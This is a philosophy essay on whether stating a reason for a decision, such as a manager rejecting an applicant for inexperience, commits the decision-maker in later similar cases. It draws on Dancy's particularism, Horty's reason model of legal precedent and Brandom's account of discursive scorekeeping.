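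In *Ethics without reasons*, Crisp (2007) objects that none of the reasons in Dancy's examples is ultimate. Perhaps inexperience matters to the manager only because beginners make expensive mistakes, and the risk of expensive mistakes counts against hiring anyone, trained or not. Crisp thinks it hard to deny that some considerations always count the same way, such as the fact that an action causes suffering to a non-rational being. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Cullity also defends the view that some considerations count differently in different cases while others do not. If they are right, the second step may hold for ultimate reasons. But the manager would then have a much broader commitment than he seemed to take on, just as privacy covered far more than contraception. The risk of expensive mistakes would also count against a careless applicant with twenty years in the trade,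 even though nobody had such an applicant in mind when the manager wrote his letter.

Other philosophers accept that reasons are general but allow for exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong under normal or privileged conditions. A game in which deception is part of the fun doesn't meet those conditions, so the generalization doesn't apply there. Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to sentences such as "mosquitoes have wings" and "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus". Both are true, but the second has far more exceptions. A manager whose commitment was like the second sentence could hire many beginners without breaking it.

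Dancy himself accepts that if a feature counts one way in one case and another way in a similar case, some other difference between the cases must explain this. He has also suggested that some considerations have a default status. Pain, for example, is bad unless something explains why it is not. We could weaken the second step in the same way, so that what counts in favour of *A* in one case also counts in favour of it in others, unless something about them explains why it doesn't. The manager's ignoring the second applicant's inexperience would then call for an explanation, but holding it against him would not. Legal theorists have built formal models of reasons that allow exceptions.

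### Captain Vere

The philosopher Peter Winch made a different objection in 1965, using Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. In the story, an officer on a warship falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor, of mutiny. Billy's stammer keeps him from answering, so he strikes the officer, and the blow kills him. The penalty is death, and Captain Vere condemns Billy despite considering him innocent. Winch concluded that he himself could not have condemned Billy. But according to Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Winch thought Vere had in a sense acted rightly, for someone who saw the situation from Vere's position.

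If Winch is right, Vere can truly say "I ought to condemn him" without implying that anyone else in his place ought to do the same. According to an essay in The Montreal Review, Winch exempted only a certain class of first-person moral judgments from universalizability.

*A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006) defends Winch and maintains that nobody has refuted him, although many moral realists would insist that either Winch or Vere was mistaken. One reply is to count a person's character among the circumstances. If Vere could bring himself to condemn Billy and Winch could not, their situations were not relevantly similar, and each verdict holds for anyone like the man who reached it. Alweiss (2003), in *On Moral Dilemmas*, argues that Winch's examples show only that moral theory has failed to resolve some dilemmas we face, and that this does not make universalizability useless.

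Even if Winch's argument succeeds, it does not much help the manager. The three-step argument is only about which considerations count. Winch and Vere could agree that Billy's innocence counted against hanging him and that the need for discipline counted in favour, and still reach different verdicts. Thomas is interested in such examples, where both people broadly accept the same considerations, though he finds it unclear whether Winch's is one of them. Winch also compares two people facing the same decision, whereas the manager is one person facing two. If a colleague said that she would never have turned the first applicant down, Winch would allow that she and the manager were both right. To defend himself with Winch's argument, the manager would have to say that something in himself had changed between the two decisions, as if Vere had hanged one sailor and then found that he could not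 hang another. That may happen, but it would be a fact about the manager, like the donor's running out of money, and the first applicant might not think it a good reason for treating her differently.

### What makes two cases relevantly similar

A more general objection is that the second step depends on what "relevantly similar" means. If two cases have to be alike in every respect, the step is true but useless, because no two applicants are. If they only have to share *F*, it is false for the reasons Dancy gives. If they have to share everything that affects whether *F* counts, it is true, but the manager can't apply it until he knows what affects whether inexperience counts, and that is what he needed to find out.

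Bennett, in *Moral Argument*, shows how someone could exploit this by describing the subject of any judgment completely and adopting the principle that anything fitting the description deserves the same judgment. The manager could honestly promise to reject every applicant exactly like the first, down to her shoes, and the promise would put no practical limit on his later decisions. Bennett reports Hare's answer that universalizability has consequences even in this weak form. In his own moral arguments, Hare often asked people to imagine a case exactly like the actual one except that they were in the other person's position. That might make the manager wonder whether he was fair to the first applicant, but it wouldn't settle whom he should hire next.

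Giving a reason makes Bennett's trick harder to play. A decision without a reason leaves open which features of the case mattered, much as the adder's past answers left open whether she meant plus or quus. One of Schauer's examples is *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), which made a car manufacturer liable to the consumer for injuries from a defective part, even though the two had no contract. The outcome alone would have fitted a rule about Buicks or a rule about cars. But Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave a reason about manufacturers, so makers of other products had to take notice.

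In the same way, the manager who says "she lacks experience" tells everyone which feature to look for in the next applicant, and this is at least part of what his statement adds. If he had sent a form letter, he could later explain accepting another inexperienced applicant by mentioning any difference between the two, such as a spelling mistake in the first one's covering letter. Once he has given inexperience as his reason, he has to show that it matters less in the second case or that something outweighs it. If he says the real reason was the spelling, he admits that he misstated his reason.

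Philosophers disagree about how much the manager has to say, but they agree that two cases must differ in some relevant way if we are to judge them differently. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy considers several further demands. The most lenient requires the manager only to believe there is a difference, even if he has no idea what it is. A stricter one requires him to give a reason for judging the cases differently, and a generalist might also ask for a principle that covers all cases like them. The lenient demand is too weak to support any complaint, because a manager who hired someone as a favour could also say that he sensed a difference. The other two are more similar than they seem, because any difference the manager names is another reason his colleagues can hold him to. If he says that the second applicant speaks Polish, for example, then by the same three steps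 that should count in favour of later applicants who speak Polish.

Dancy recognises that people who want to excuse themselves can always find some difference between cases. He advises them to look again, as hard as they can, at the reasons in the case before them, and admits that this is not infallible. The first applicant cannot see how hard the manager looked, but she can judge whether speaking Polish is useful in a business where half the customers speak it.

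### From counting in favour to having to act

Even if inexperience counts against the second applicant as much as it counted against the first, it doesn't follow that the manager must turn him down. Normative reasons are only *pro tanto*, which means that other reasons can outweigh them. The philosopher W. D. Ross based his theory of duty on principles of this kind, which Dancy calls contributory. Ross thought that an unjust act could still be the right thing to do if enough depended on it. Every step of the three-step argument is contributory, so an outstanding reference may outweigh the second applicant's inexperience.

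Hare connects "ought" to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, on his account, "I ought to turn him down" entails a command to oneself, so anyone who sincerely accepts it will intend to do it if he can. The obvious objection is that people often think they ought to do things they have no intention of doing. But even if Hare is right about "ought", his thesis only takes us from one "ought" to another, so it doesn't get us to action from a reason such as "she lacks experience", which is not an "ought".

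Meilaender (1980), in *If It's Right for You, Is It Right for Me?*, doubts that universalizability holds even for everything we call right. He would limit it chiefly to perfect duties, strict duties that leave no room for choice, because applying it more widely would leave people no freedom to follow a vocation. A woman who becomes a nurse because sick people need care does not have to think that her brother was wrong to become a plumber, even though he also knew that sick people need care.

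Still, there are limits to how far a person can treat something as a reason without acting on it. If the manager said every week that inexperience counted against people, and every week hired beginners with nothing else to recommend them, we would stop believing him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Selim Berker argues that "counting in favour" becomes hard to understand if reasons do not combine into verdicts in any way we could state. By giving inexperience as *the* reason for turning the first applicant down, the manager also suggested that it was enough to outweigh whatever she had in her favour. That makes it awkward for him to hire someone with less experience and no greater strengths.

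The argument also leaves him free to take the first judgment back. Consider two judgments that he might make:

- *J*1: Inexperience counted against the first applicant.
- *J*2: Inexperience does not count against the second applicant, whose case is relevantly similar.

The second step establishes only that *J*1 and *J*2 are not both true. If the manager is sure of *J*1, he should give up *J*2. But he may be surer of *J*2. Perhaps he has met the second applicant, who seems capable, and can find no difference that would explain why inexperience mattered in one case and not the other. He can then conclude that inexperience should not have counted against the first applicant. Hare allowed for this when he said that we need not adopt our principles permanently.

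Someone who has promised to come on Saturday can't escape the promise by deciding on Friday that it was a mistake. Nothing in the three-step argument similarly prevents the manager from taking back his earlier judgment, so the argument doesn't show by itself that he bound himself by stating a reason. If he does take the judgment back, he has to admit that he gave the first applicant a bad reason and perhaps that he had no good one. Whether he may do this as often as he likes depends on what consistency over time requires of him.

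The manager who hired a beginner as a favour to a friend still believes that inexperience counted against the first applicant, and he can point to no relevant difference between the two applicants. If he ignored the second applicant's inexperience, he was inconsistent. But he may say that he did count it and gave more weight to obliging his friend. In that case, the argument does not show that he was inconsistent. The remaining objection is that favours to friends should not count in hiring, and anyone could raise it without having heard his reason.

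## A formal model of how stated reasons constrain later decisions

A manager may say that he held inexperience against both applicants but gave it less weight the second time. His colleagues would find this hard to dispute, because they can't see how he weighed anything. But they may know what each applicant had in their favour and against them, and which consideration he said decided each case. The philosopher John Horty has shown that this information is enough to test a series of decisions for consistency, without assigning numerical weights to the reasons.

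Horty built his theory for courts, starting from a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), Lamond argued that a court that sets a precedent is judging where the balance of reasons lies in the case before it, not making a rule, and that later courts must decide their own cases on the basis that the earlier court judged correctly. Horty formalizes this idea in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025) and calls the result the reason model. He thinks people reason the same way outside the law, for example when a family works out its own rules.

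### Cases and rankings

The model describes a dispute as a set of factors, each of which favours one side. A decided case is a triple ⟨*X*, *r*, *s*⟩, where *X* is the set of factors present, *s* is the side that won, and *r* is a rule of the form "if *R*, decide for *s*". The premise *R* is the reason the court stated. It must consist of one or more factors from *X*, all favouring *s*.

Each decision ranks some reasons above others. Let *U* be a reason for the losing side and *V* a reason for the winning side. The decision ranks *V* above *U*, written *U* < *V*, if:

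- every factor in *U* was present in *X*, and
- *V* includes every factor in *R*.

The stated reason therefore outranks all the factors in the loser's favour combined. So does any stronger reason, meaning one that adds further factors on the winner's side. But if the court didn't cite a factor that helped the winner, the decision doesn't settle how much that factor is worth alone, because the court may have thought it decisive or worthless.

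To find out whether a new decision is allowed, we add it to the record of past cases and pool all the rankings. The record is inconsistent if it contains both *U* < *V* and *V* < *U* for some pair of reasons. A court may not make a decision that turns a consistent record into an inconsistent one.

A quicker check is possible because two decisions for opposite sides conflict exactly when the reason stated in each case was also present in the other. Each reason then outweighs the other in one case, so the decisions don't establish which is more important.

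### Emma, Max and the television

Horty's main example is about Jack and Jo, parents who have agreed to treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. One night Emma, who has just turned nine, asks Jo if she can stay up and watch television. She has done her chores and her homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo says yes, because Emma is now nine. The next night Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same thing. He has done his chores but hasn't done his homework or finished his dinner. Jack wants to refuse, and Max objects that he is well over nine.

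Two factors favour television here, being at least nine (*a*) and having done one's chores (*c*). Two count against it, an unfinished dinner (*d*) and unfinished homework (*h*). Emma's facts were {*a*, *c*, *d*} and Jo's reason was {*a*}, so her decision created these rankings:

{*d*} < {*a*} and {*d*} < {*a*, *c*}

Max's facts are {*a*, *c*, *d*, *h*}. If Jack refuses because Max left his dinner, he ranks {*d*} above everything in Max's favour, including {*a*}. But Jo ranked {*a*} above {*d*} the night before, so Jack may not refuse for that reason, because the record would then contain both {*d*} < {*a*} and {*a*} < {*d*}.

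If he refuses because Max hasn't done his homework, his decision creates these rankings instead:

{*a*} < {*h*}, {*c*} < {*h*} and {*a*, *c*} < {*h*}

None of them contradicts Jo, who never had to compare age with unfinished homework because Emma had done hers. Jack could also give the dinner and the homework together as his reason, since Emma's case did not include both factors in {*d*, *h*}, but he can't give the dinner alone.

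Jack doesn't have to refuse. If he lets Max watch because Max is over nine, he ranks age above dinner and homework together, which is also consistent with Jo's decision. The parents hadn't yet settled how age compares with homework, so whichever parent decided first would settle it for both.

Suppose Jack does refuse, and on the third night Emma has done her chores and eaten her dinner but hasn't touched her homework. Jo would like to say yes again. The only factors in Emma's favour are her age and her chores, and Jack has ranked unfinished homework above the two combined. Jo has to refuse, unless she can cite something new on Emma's side, such as a visit from her grandmother. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty suggests that courts build a shared ranking of reasons in the same way, piece by piece, without any single court having to plan it.

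### What difference the wording makes

The same method shows what the manager committed himself to when he said "because she lacks experience". Suppose the first applicant also had mistakes in her covering letter but had a good reference. Call inexperience *i*, the mistakes *m* and the good reference *g*. The facts of her case were {*i*, *m*, *g*}, and the manager rejected her.

If he gave {*i*} as his reason, he ranked inexperience above a good reference. If he gave {*i*, *m*}, he ranked only the combination above a good reference, and he might still think a good reference outweighs inexperience in someone who writes carefully. The table shows how he must treat two later applicants who also have good references and nothing else in their favour.

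| Reason he gave for the rejection | Inexperienced, with a careful letter {*i*, *g*} | Experienced, with a careless letter {*m*, *g*} |
|---|---|---|
| She lacks experience {*i*} | Must reject | May hire |
| Her letter is careless {*m*} | May hire | Must reject |
| Both {*i*, *m*} | May hire | May hire |

A decision-maker commits himself to less when he adds factors to his reason, because a later applicant must share all of them before the reason applies. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, makes the same point about courts.

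We can state this generally. An earlier decision for side *s* compels the same outcome in a new case when two conditions hold:

- the new case contains every factor in the stated reason *R*, and
- the new case contains no factor for the other side that was absent from the earlier one.

A longer stated reason makes the condition about *R* harder to meet and leaves the other condition unchanged. If a court cites every factor in the winner's favour, its decision binds later courts only in cases at least as strong for that side, meaning cases with all of those factors and no new ones that favour the loser. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* ("with stronger reason") reasoning. If the manager rejected someone with two faults and one merit, he must also reject anyone who has the same faults and no further merits.

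Under the a fortiori model, also called the result model, a later court considers the facts and outcome of the earlier case but ignores the reason the earlier court gave. Some legal theorists think that precedents never constrain courts more than this. The model fits a manager who sends form letters that give no reason. He is bound exactly as if he had cited everything against the first applicant, so he still can't treat a plainly weaker candidate better. If he states {*i*}, he also commits himself to rejecting the beginner with the careful letter, whom he could have hired had he given no reason.

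If he hires that beginner anyway and cites the good reference, he ranks {*g*} above {*i*} after ranking {*i*} above {*g*}. He must then both hire and reject the next applicant with the same two factors. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), which extends such models to automated classifiers, includes a similar pair of decisions that require opposite outcomes in a later case.

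If the second applicant speaks Polish (*p*), so that his facts are {*i*, *g*, *p*}, the manager may hire him for that reason, since the first applicant didn't speak it. But the manager then ranks {*p*} above {*i*}, and the next inexperienced Polish speaker can hold him to that ranking. Citing {*g*, *p*} instead would commit the manager to less, because it helps only Polish speakers who also have good references.

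Under the model, the manager therefore needs more than just any difference between the applicants to justify hiring a later beginner. The difference has to count in favour of hiring and be part of the reason on which he now acts. It also has to be new, because he has already decided that inexperience outweighs whatever the first applicant had in her favour. A later applicant's freckles might be new, but they don't count in favour of hiring. The manager still doesn't have to decide every case about a beginner in the same way.

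The manager who hired a beginner as a favour to a friend could also pass this test by listing his friend's request as a factor in favour of hiring and giving it as his reason. The record would then show that he ranks favours above experience, and the next beginner with a well-connected friend could quote it. Most managers would not want that on record. If he cites the good reference instead, he keeps his motive private but contradicts his first decision.

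### Rules and ordinary events

Horty compares the reason model with several other accounts of what a precedent does. The simplest treats a court's stated reason as a strict rule. Jo's decision would then establish that children aged nine or over may stay up and watch television, and Max would be right to insist on it. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin defend such a model for the law, in which a later court must follow an earlier court's rule wherever it applies, unless the later court has the authority to overrule the decision and does so.

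Many legal theorists think this is stricter than what courts do. They hold that a later court may change the rule to fit facts the earlier court didn't face. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who compared such corrections to the lead ruler used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of a stone. But if judges may change a rule whenever they dislike the result, it is hard to see how the rule constrains them.

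Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, answered that judges may change a rule only by adding conditions that narrow it. The narrower rule must still support the outcome of the case that introduced the original rule, and the outcomes of any later cases that relied on it.

Lamond's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a trustee who wrongly gives trust property to someone who hasn't paid for it. A court orders the recipient to return it. In a later case, a different recipient has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let this recipient keep it by ruling that people who haven't paid must return such property unless they have relied, to their disadvantage, on having it. This rule is narrower than the old one, but the first recipient would still have to return the property under it.

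Jack can do the same by adding "unless they have failed to complete their homework" to Jo's rule. He can't change it to "girls may stay up", because that would cover a seven-year-old girl, and Jo's rule didn't. He also can't limit it to children who have finished their dinner, because Emma hadn't finished hers, so the new rule would no longer support Jo's decision.

These are the same results that the reason model gave. Horty proves that the two models always allow the same decisions when courts narrow a rule by adding an exception for the reason on which they decide the new case. To see why in a single case, suppose Jack wants to refuse Max for some reason *N*, so he adds "unless *N*" to Jo's rule. The rule still supports Jo's decision only if *N* wasn't fully present in Emma's case. In the reason model, Jack may rely on *N* only if Jo hasn't already ranked it below Emma's age, which again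 means that *N* wasn't fully present in Emma's case.

The equivalence helps justify Raz's conditions. A later court might wonder why it should only narrow an earlier rule when some other change would improve the rule more. Horty answers that the conditions preserve the earlier court's judgment about which reasons mattered more. The later court may disagree about the rule's wording or about cases nobody had considered, but not about the comparison the earlier court made.

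The other extreme is what Horty calls the natural model, on which Jack would take account of Jo's decision as he would any other event. Max may be upset if he has to go to bed when his sister didn't, and Jo may be annoyed that Jack has undermined her. Those may be good reasons to let Max stay up. But if Jack thinks an unfinished dinner matters more than a child's age, he can act on that, because Jo's decision to the contrary has no authority over him.

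Lamond thinks individuals normally treat their own past decisions in this way. We may rely on an old decision as a shortcut if we think it was right, and other people's reliance on it may give us a reason to stick to it. But if we come to doubt it, we reconsider the question on its merits. Someone who notices that two of his decisions seem inconsistent may decide that the earlier one was a mistake, or even believe that both were right without knowing how to reconcile them. Lamond contrasts this with institutions, which often treat their past decisions as binding whether or not they still think them correct.

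Horty, by contrast, believes that we reason with precedents all the time. His household example doesn't quite settle the disagreement, because Jack and Jo have agreed to respect each other's decisions and so have set up a small institution. The manager's case is somewhere in between. He acts for a company, which applicants may expect to treat them alike from one week to the next, but perhaps nobody told him that his rejection letters were precedents. The natural model would seem much closer to the truth if he were making a personal choice, such as picking a tennis partner.

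### Distinguishing, reinterpreting and overruling

When Jack cites Max's homework, he distinguishes Emma's case. This doesn't imply that Jo was wrong to let Emma stay up, and every ranking from her decision remains in force. Jack also adds rankings of his own, so the family has less freedom afterwards. To overrule Jo, he would have to remove her decision from the record, along with every ranking that depends on it alone. He could then refuse Max because of his dinner, but he would be saying that Jo got Emma's case wrong.

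On the strict rule model, it is harder to tell distinguishing from overruling, because a court that makes an exception to a rule has also changed the rule. Horty lists the clear separation of the two among the reason model's advantages. The difference matters to courts because a lower court may distinguish a higher court's decision but cannot overrule it, and an appeal court that wants to overrule its own decision usually needs to show more than that it now disagrees.

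One way of avoiding a precedent doesn't fit neatly into either category. Mullins imagines a court that rules for an airline after it refused to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The crocodile was restrained, on a leash or in a cage, but the court decides that the safety or hygiene risk outweighs this. Another passenger then sues because the airline wouldn't carry her assistance dog, which was also restrained and posed some risk. The court can't rule for her on the ground that the dog was restrained, because risk outweighed restraint in the crocodile case. But it can distinguish that case and rule for her on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal.

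Now suppose an assistance dog is not restrained. The reason the court gave in the earlier case still applies, and the airline can cite only the risk, which that reason has already outweighed. The court must therefore rule for the passenger. To avoid this, it might say that its earlier decision depended on the dog being both an assistance animal and restrained. Both facts were true in the earlier case, but the court had mentioned only the first.

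Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The earlier passenger still wins, and the court still ranks the combination of the two facts above the risk, but it no longer ranks being an assistance animal, by itself, above the risk. Horty considers this an implied form of overruling, while Lamond has described it as a second way of distinguishing. Mullins takes a position between them and calls it "constrained overruling", because the court withdraws part of what it decided but is still bound by the facts and outcome of the earlier case. The House of Lords did this with an English doctrine that employers were not liable when one employee injured another. Before Parliament abolished the doctrine, the Lords got around it by reading the earlier cases as applying only when both employees were engaged in the same enterprise or activity.

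The manager could try this too. He might explain, "When I said she lacked experience, I meant that she lacked experience and couldn't write a letter." He would then be free to hire the beginner with the careful letter. But if he may reinterpret his stated reasons whenever he likes, they hardly constrain him. Mullins proves that if later courts reinterpret every past decision as narrowly as its facts allow, the reason model becomes identical to the a fortiori model. The manager who gave reasons would then have the same commitments as the one who sent form letters.

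Mullins thinks that in practice several things limit the damage. Perhaps only courts with the power to overrule should be able to reinterpret precedents in this way. Also, a court that has to reinterpret a decision, unlike one that can ignore it, must offer a new reading and defend it.

Courts also find it harder to reinterpret a reason that they have already applied to varied facts. Suppose a court gives the same reason as before when it rules for another passenger, whose assistance dog was unrestrained but had its own ticket. Nobody can now say that the reason was always "a restrained assistance animal", because this dog wasn't restrained. A determined court could still read one decision as depending on the restraint and the other on the ticket. Mullins is inclined to think that nothing formally prohibits this, but that the court would look opportunistic.

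The same goes for the manager. After a single rejection, his colleagues might believe him if he says that the letter was part of his reason. But they won't believe him if he has turned down five people for lack of experience and three of them wrote beautiful letters.

Another response is to count the missing restraint as a factor in the airline's favour. The court could then distinguish the earlier case in the ordinary way, without reinterpreting it. This seems natural for dogs, but Mullins points out that it doesn't always work. If a company bribes a rival's employee to get a trade secret, the bribe counts against it in court, but not having paid a bribe doesn't count in a company's favour. Also, a lack of evidence that a dog was restrained doesn't show that it was running loose.

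### What the model takes as given

Someone has to decide what the factors are before applying Horty's test. In one of Lamond's examples, a woman falls ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court holds the manufacturer liable. The relevant factor might be that the product was a drink, something to be consumed, or an article for human use. Lamond notes that the rest of a judgment often favours one level of generality but sometimes leaves the level unclear.

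"Lack of experience" is open to interpretation in the same way, since it could mean too little time in the trade or too little time dealing with customers. Experience also comes in degrees, but in the simple version of the model an applicant either lacks it or doesn't. Horty extends the model to factors that vary in degree, but this requires refining the ranking of reasons.

Some legal realists, who doubt that legal materials determine what judges decide, think that this choice of description gives judges most of the freedom they want. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues on his blog, Leiter Reports (2022), that a judge who dislikes a binding precedent can often properly distinguish it rather than ignore it, because the law places few limits on what she may count as a relevant similarity. The reason model does not prevent this, because if a judge can add a new factor to the list whenever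 she needs one, she can always keep the record consistent. Under the model, however, she must state the factor and accept the resulting ranking, so her freedom shrinks as long as later courts hold her to her list.

The model also fixes in advance which side each factor favours, so it cannot directly represent reasons that Dancy thinks lose their force or change sides. We can treat six months of training as a factor that favours hiring and outranks inexperience. That gives the right verdict, but Dancy would say that inexperience may not count against a trained candidate at all.

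Sometimes it isn't clear which reason a court has given. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), a child died in a car accident while her mother and sister watched. Under the existing test, the sister could claim for emotional distress because she had been close enough to be in danger herself, but the mother could not. The California court thought this was arbitrary and allowed the mother's claim. It did not set a new test, but said later courts should consider how near the claimant was to the accident, whether she saw it directly, and how closely she was related to the victim. Judge Burke, dissenting, complained that trial courts would have to decide how near and how closely related a person had to be.

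The considerations the court listed might form a single reason that applies only when all of them are present, or each might count separately, so that a very close relationship could make up for greater distance. At least one later court weighed them rather than treating them as necessary conditions. The two readings give *R* different contents, so how far *R* binds later courts depends on the reading.

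Stevens (2020) argues in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* that a court can be justified in leaving matters this open. Jeremy Waldron argues that respect for the rule of law obliges courts to formulate a general norm, so that people know where they stand. Stevens agrees that judges should give reasons for their decisions, and that the common law should eventually produce clear general norms. But a judge may be confident that the mother deserves to win and still be unsure exactly who else does. If the judge lays down a bad norm, later courts and litigants have to live with it. Stevens concludes that judges may sometimes contribute more to the law by stating their reasons and letting a norm emerge from later cases.

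On the reason model, such a judge still constrains later courts, because she has ranked the mother's reasons above the defendant's. Burke complained that it would be hard to tell when those reasons applied. Similarly, the manager who tells an applicant that she lacks experience has stated a reason that can constrain him next week, without setting a three-year minimum.

The model can show that a manager ranked inexperience above a good reference and later below it, but it can't explain why he should care about the contradiction. Courts have a doctrine that requires them to respect earlier decisions, and Jack and Jo have their agreement. The manager has only told an applicant why he turned her down, so anyone who wants to hold him to that ranking has to explain what entitles them to do so.

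## Commitment as a standing among speakers

Making a claim to other people may be enough to commit a person. The American philosopher Robert Brandom set out this view in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and applied it to reasons for acting in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* (1998). He thinks that anyone who says something, or does something on purpose, becomes answerable for it, and that others can always ask what entitles him to it. A commitment in this sense is a standing among other speakers, rather like owing money. A person can have it without feeling bound or having meant to take it on.

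### Keeping score

Shapiro (2004), in *Brandom on the Normativity of Meaning*, explains that someone who asserts a claim takes on a responsibility to show that he is entitled to it if anyone questions it. He also authorises other people to repeat the claim on his word. If the manager tells a colleague that the first applicant has only two years in the trade, she may pass this on to head office and refer them to him if they doubt it.

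Brandom adapts an idea of the philosopher David Lewis, who compared conversations to games with a score. The score is everything each speaker is committed and entitled to. With no official scorer, each participant keeps a score for everyone, herself included, and updates it after every remark.

Canale (2025), in *Inferential Authority in Practical Reasoning*, illustrates this with a prosecutor who says that the defendant was in Rome on 14 April. Three relations between claims determine what her remark does to the score:

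- Some claims carry a commitment to others. If she is committed to his having been in Rome, she is committed to his having been in Italy.
- Some claims carry an entitlement to others. If she is entitled to say that a camera in Piazza Navona recorded him that day, she is entitled to say that he was in Rome, unless there is evidence against it.
- Some claims are incompatible. If she is committed to his having been in Rome, she is not entitled to say that he spent the whole day in Florence.

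Speakers often don't notice everything they have committed themselves to. In one of Brandom's examples, someone who says that the apple in a box is a ripe Winesap is committed to its being red, because ripe Winesaps are red, even if she doesn't know what colour they are. Similarly, if the manager says that two years in the trade is too little, he is committed to one summer being too little, and so to his nephew's lacking experience, though he may not have thought of his nephew at all. In Brandom's terms, he has undertaken this commitment but not acknowledged it, and his colleague can attribute it to him as soon as she sees the connection.

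### From claims to actions

Brandom extends this account to action by treating intentions as a second kind of commitment. An intention commits a person to making something true, whereas a belief commits them to taking it to be true. The person must also be entitled to the intention, which they can show by giving a reason. Brandom's first example is "Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it."

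Davidson would have said that this reasoning is incomplete until the speaker adds that she wants to stay dry. Brandom disagrees. We infer from "It is raining" that the streets will be wet without needing another premise, and he thinks the step to opening the umbrella is just as complete. It would not be a good inference for someone who wanted to get wet, but Brandom replies that a further premise can spoil an inference that was good without it. If I strike a dry, well-made match, it will light. If I strike it in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't, but it will if it is also inside a Faraday cage, which keeps the field out. If someone has also pumped the oxygen out of the room, it won't light. Nobody could list all the conditions that might matter, but we still infer that the match will light.

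This means that even though the manager left most of his conditions unstated, his colleague may draw the inference about the next beginner until someone mentions a fact that undermines it.

Brandom proposes that "I want to stay dry" states openly that the speaker accepts a whole pattern of inferences, rather than supplying a missing premise. On his account, words such as "ought" and "obliged" do the same for other patterns. He describes three patterns, which differ in the occasions and people they cover.

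The umbrella inference follows a pattern based on preference. Anyone who accepts it because the speaker prefers to stay dry must also accept that she should stand under an awning, or remain in the car, when only that will keep her dry. The pattern extends to new situations and different actions, but it applies to people only while they have the preference. This may be why the friends of Schauer's man with the umbrella would be puzzled but would not feel wronged when he left it at home. They would suppose that he no longer minded getting wet.

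Brandom's second pattern depends on a role: "I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie." This applies to everyone who works at the bank, including those who hate neckties. But it doesn't lead to other actions the way the preference does. Other norms of the job are why bank employees should also comb their hair and not come dressed as clowns.

The third pattern applies to everyone. If repeating some gossip would harm a person to no purpose, everyone has a reason not to repeat it, whatever they want and wherever they work. Brandom denies that all reasons must really belong to a single pattern, whether preference, as followers of Hume have claimed, or unconditional obligation, as followers of Kant have claimed. He does not claim that these three patterns are the only ones.

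The manager's "because she lacks experience" could be either of the first two kinds of reason. If he dislikes training people, he also has a reason to avoid taking on apprentices. His deputy, who enjoys teaching, has no such reason, and the manager would lose his if he came to enjoy it too. If the company expects whoever does the hiring to look for experience, the manager's reason also applies to his deputy, who does the hiring in August, and saying they felt differently that week won't excuse either of them. An applicant who gets a letter from a company will probably assume that its reasons are of the second kind.

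### The second hire, move by move

Suppose a colleague hears the manager's explanation and, a week later, sees him hire the second applicant. The table shows how she might keep track of his commitments. The last two rows are alternative answers to her challenge.

| Move | What she takes him to be committed to | Whether she takes him to be entitled to it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement: he says he turned the first applicant down because she lacks experience | The first applicant's lack of experience, and inexperience as a reason to turn people down | Yes, as nobody has questioned it |
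| Incompatible act: he hires someone with one year in the trade | The same, and hiring a person who lacks experience | Not to both at once |
| Challenge: she asks why one year is enough when two years were not | The same | Not until he answers |
| Repair: he says that the second applicant speaks Polish | The same, and Polish as a reason to hire people | Yes, if the customers really do speak it |
| Withdrawal: he says that experience doesn't matter after all | The first applicant's lack of experience, and the hire | Yes, but the first rejection now has no reason behind it |

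The hire changes the score although the manager says nothing, because people may work out someone's commitments from what he does as well as from what he says. On the colleague's score, the hire conflicts with his earlier statement, because she knows of nothing that would block the inference from inexperience to rejection. The conflict is not an outright contradiction, since a person can hire someone despite a reason not to. On the manager's own score there may be no conflict, if he has known about the Polish all along.

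Her question obliges him to show that he was entitled to do what he did. If he shrugs, she can't make him answer, but she can stop relying on him. The next time he tells her that an applicant is unsuitable, she may check for herself before passing it on.

If the manager mentions the Polish, he adds a fact to the case, as the Faraday cage did with the match. Schaefer (2016) argues that Brandom's account can't let the manager regain his entitlement this way, because the relations between claims on which the account rests make it impossible to recover an entitlement once it is lost. The definition of incompatibility suggests why. If being committed to one claim simply rules out being entitled to another, it does so however many facts the manager adds. Schaefer thinks Brandom should modify the account to allow recovery. The obvious way would be to allow exceptions to incompatibility, as Brandom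 already does for inferences.

The repair would succeed even if the manager had hired the man as a favour to a friend and thought of the man's Polish only when his colleague asked. According to Brandom, a person can show that he is entitled to an action by giving reasoning he never went through beforehand. Brandom calls this acting *with* reasons, and distinguishes it from acting *for* reasons, where the reasoning brings the action about. So a clean score shows only what the manager now has to stand by, not whether he was honest about his motives.

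A person may also withdraw a commitment. Brandom says intentions resemble claims rather than promises. They are not owed to anyone in particular, and a person can change his mind at any time "essentially without penalty". The manager therefore wrongs nobody just by ceasing to care about experience.

Withdrawing his reason can still weaken his position, because other items on the score depended on it, including the first rejection and perhaps things his colleague has said. If she told a recruitment agency, on his word, that beginners were unsuitable, she can no longer defend this by referring the agency to him. He also can't withdraw his reason retroactively. Brandom holds that a commitment has consequences for as long as it is in force, so the manager still has to answer for anything he did that week that conflicted with it.

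He might also do neither. Suppose he has no difference to point to and still thinks inexperience counts against people, but hired the man anyway to please his friend. When his colleague challenges him, he says, "I know, I should have turned him down." Philosophers call this weakness of will, and many have found it puzzling that someone can sincerely judge he ought to do one thing and intentionally do another.

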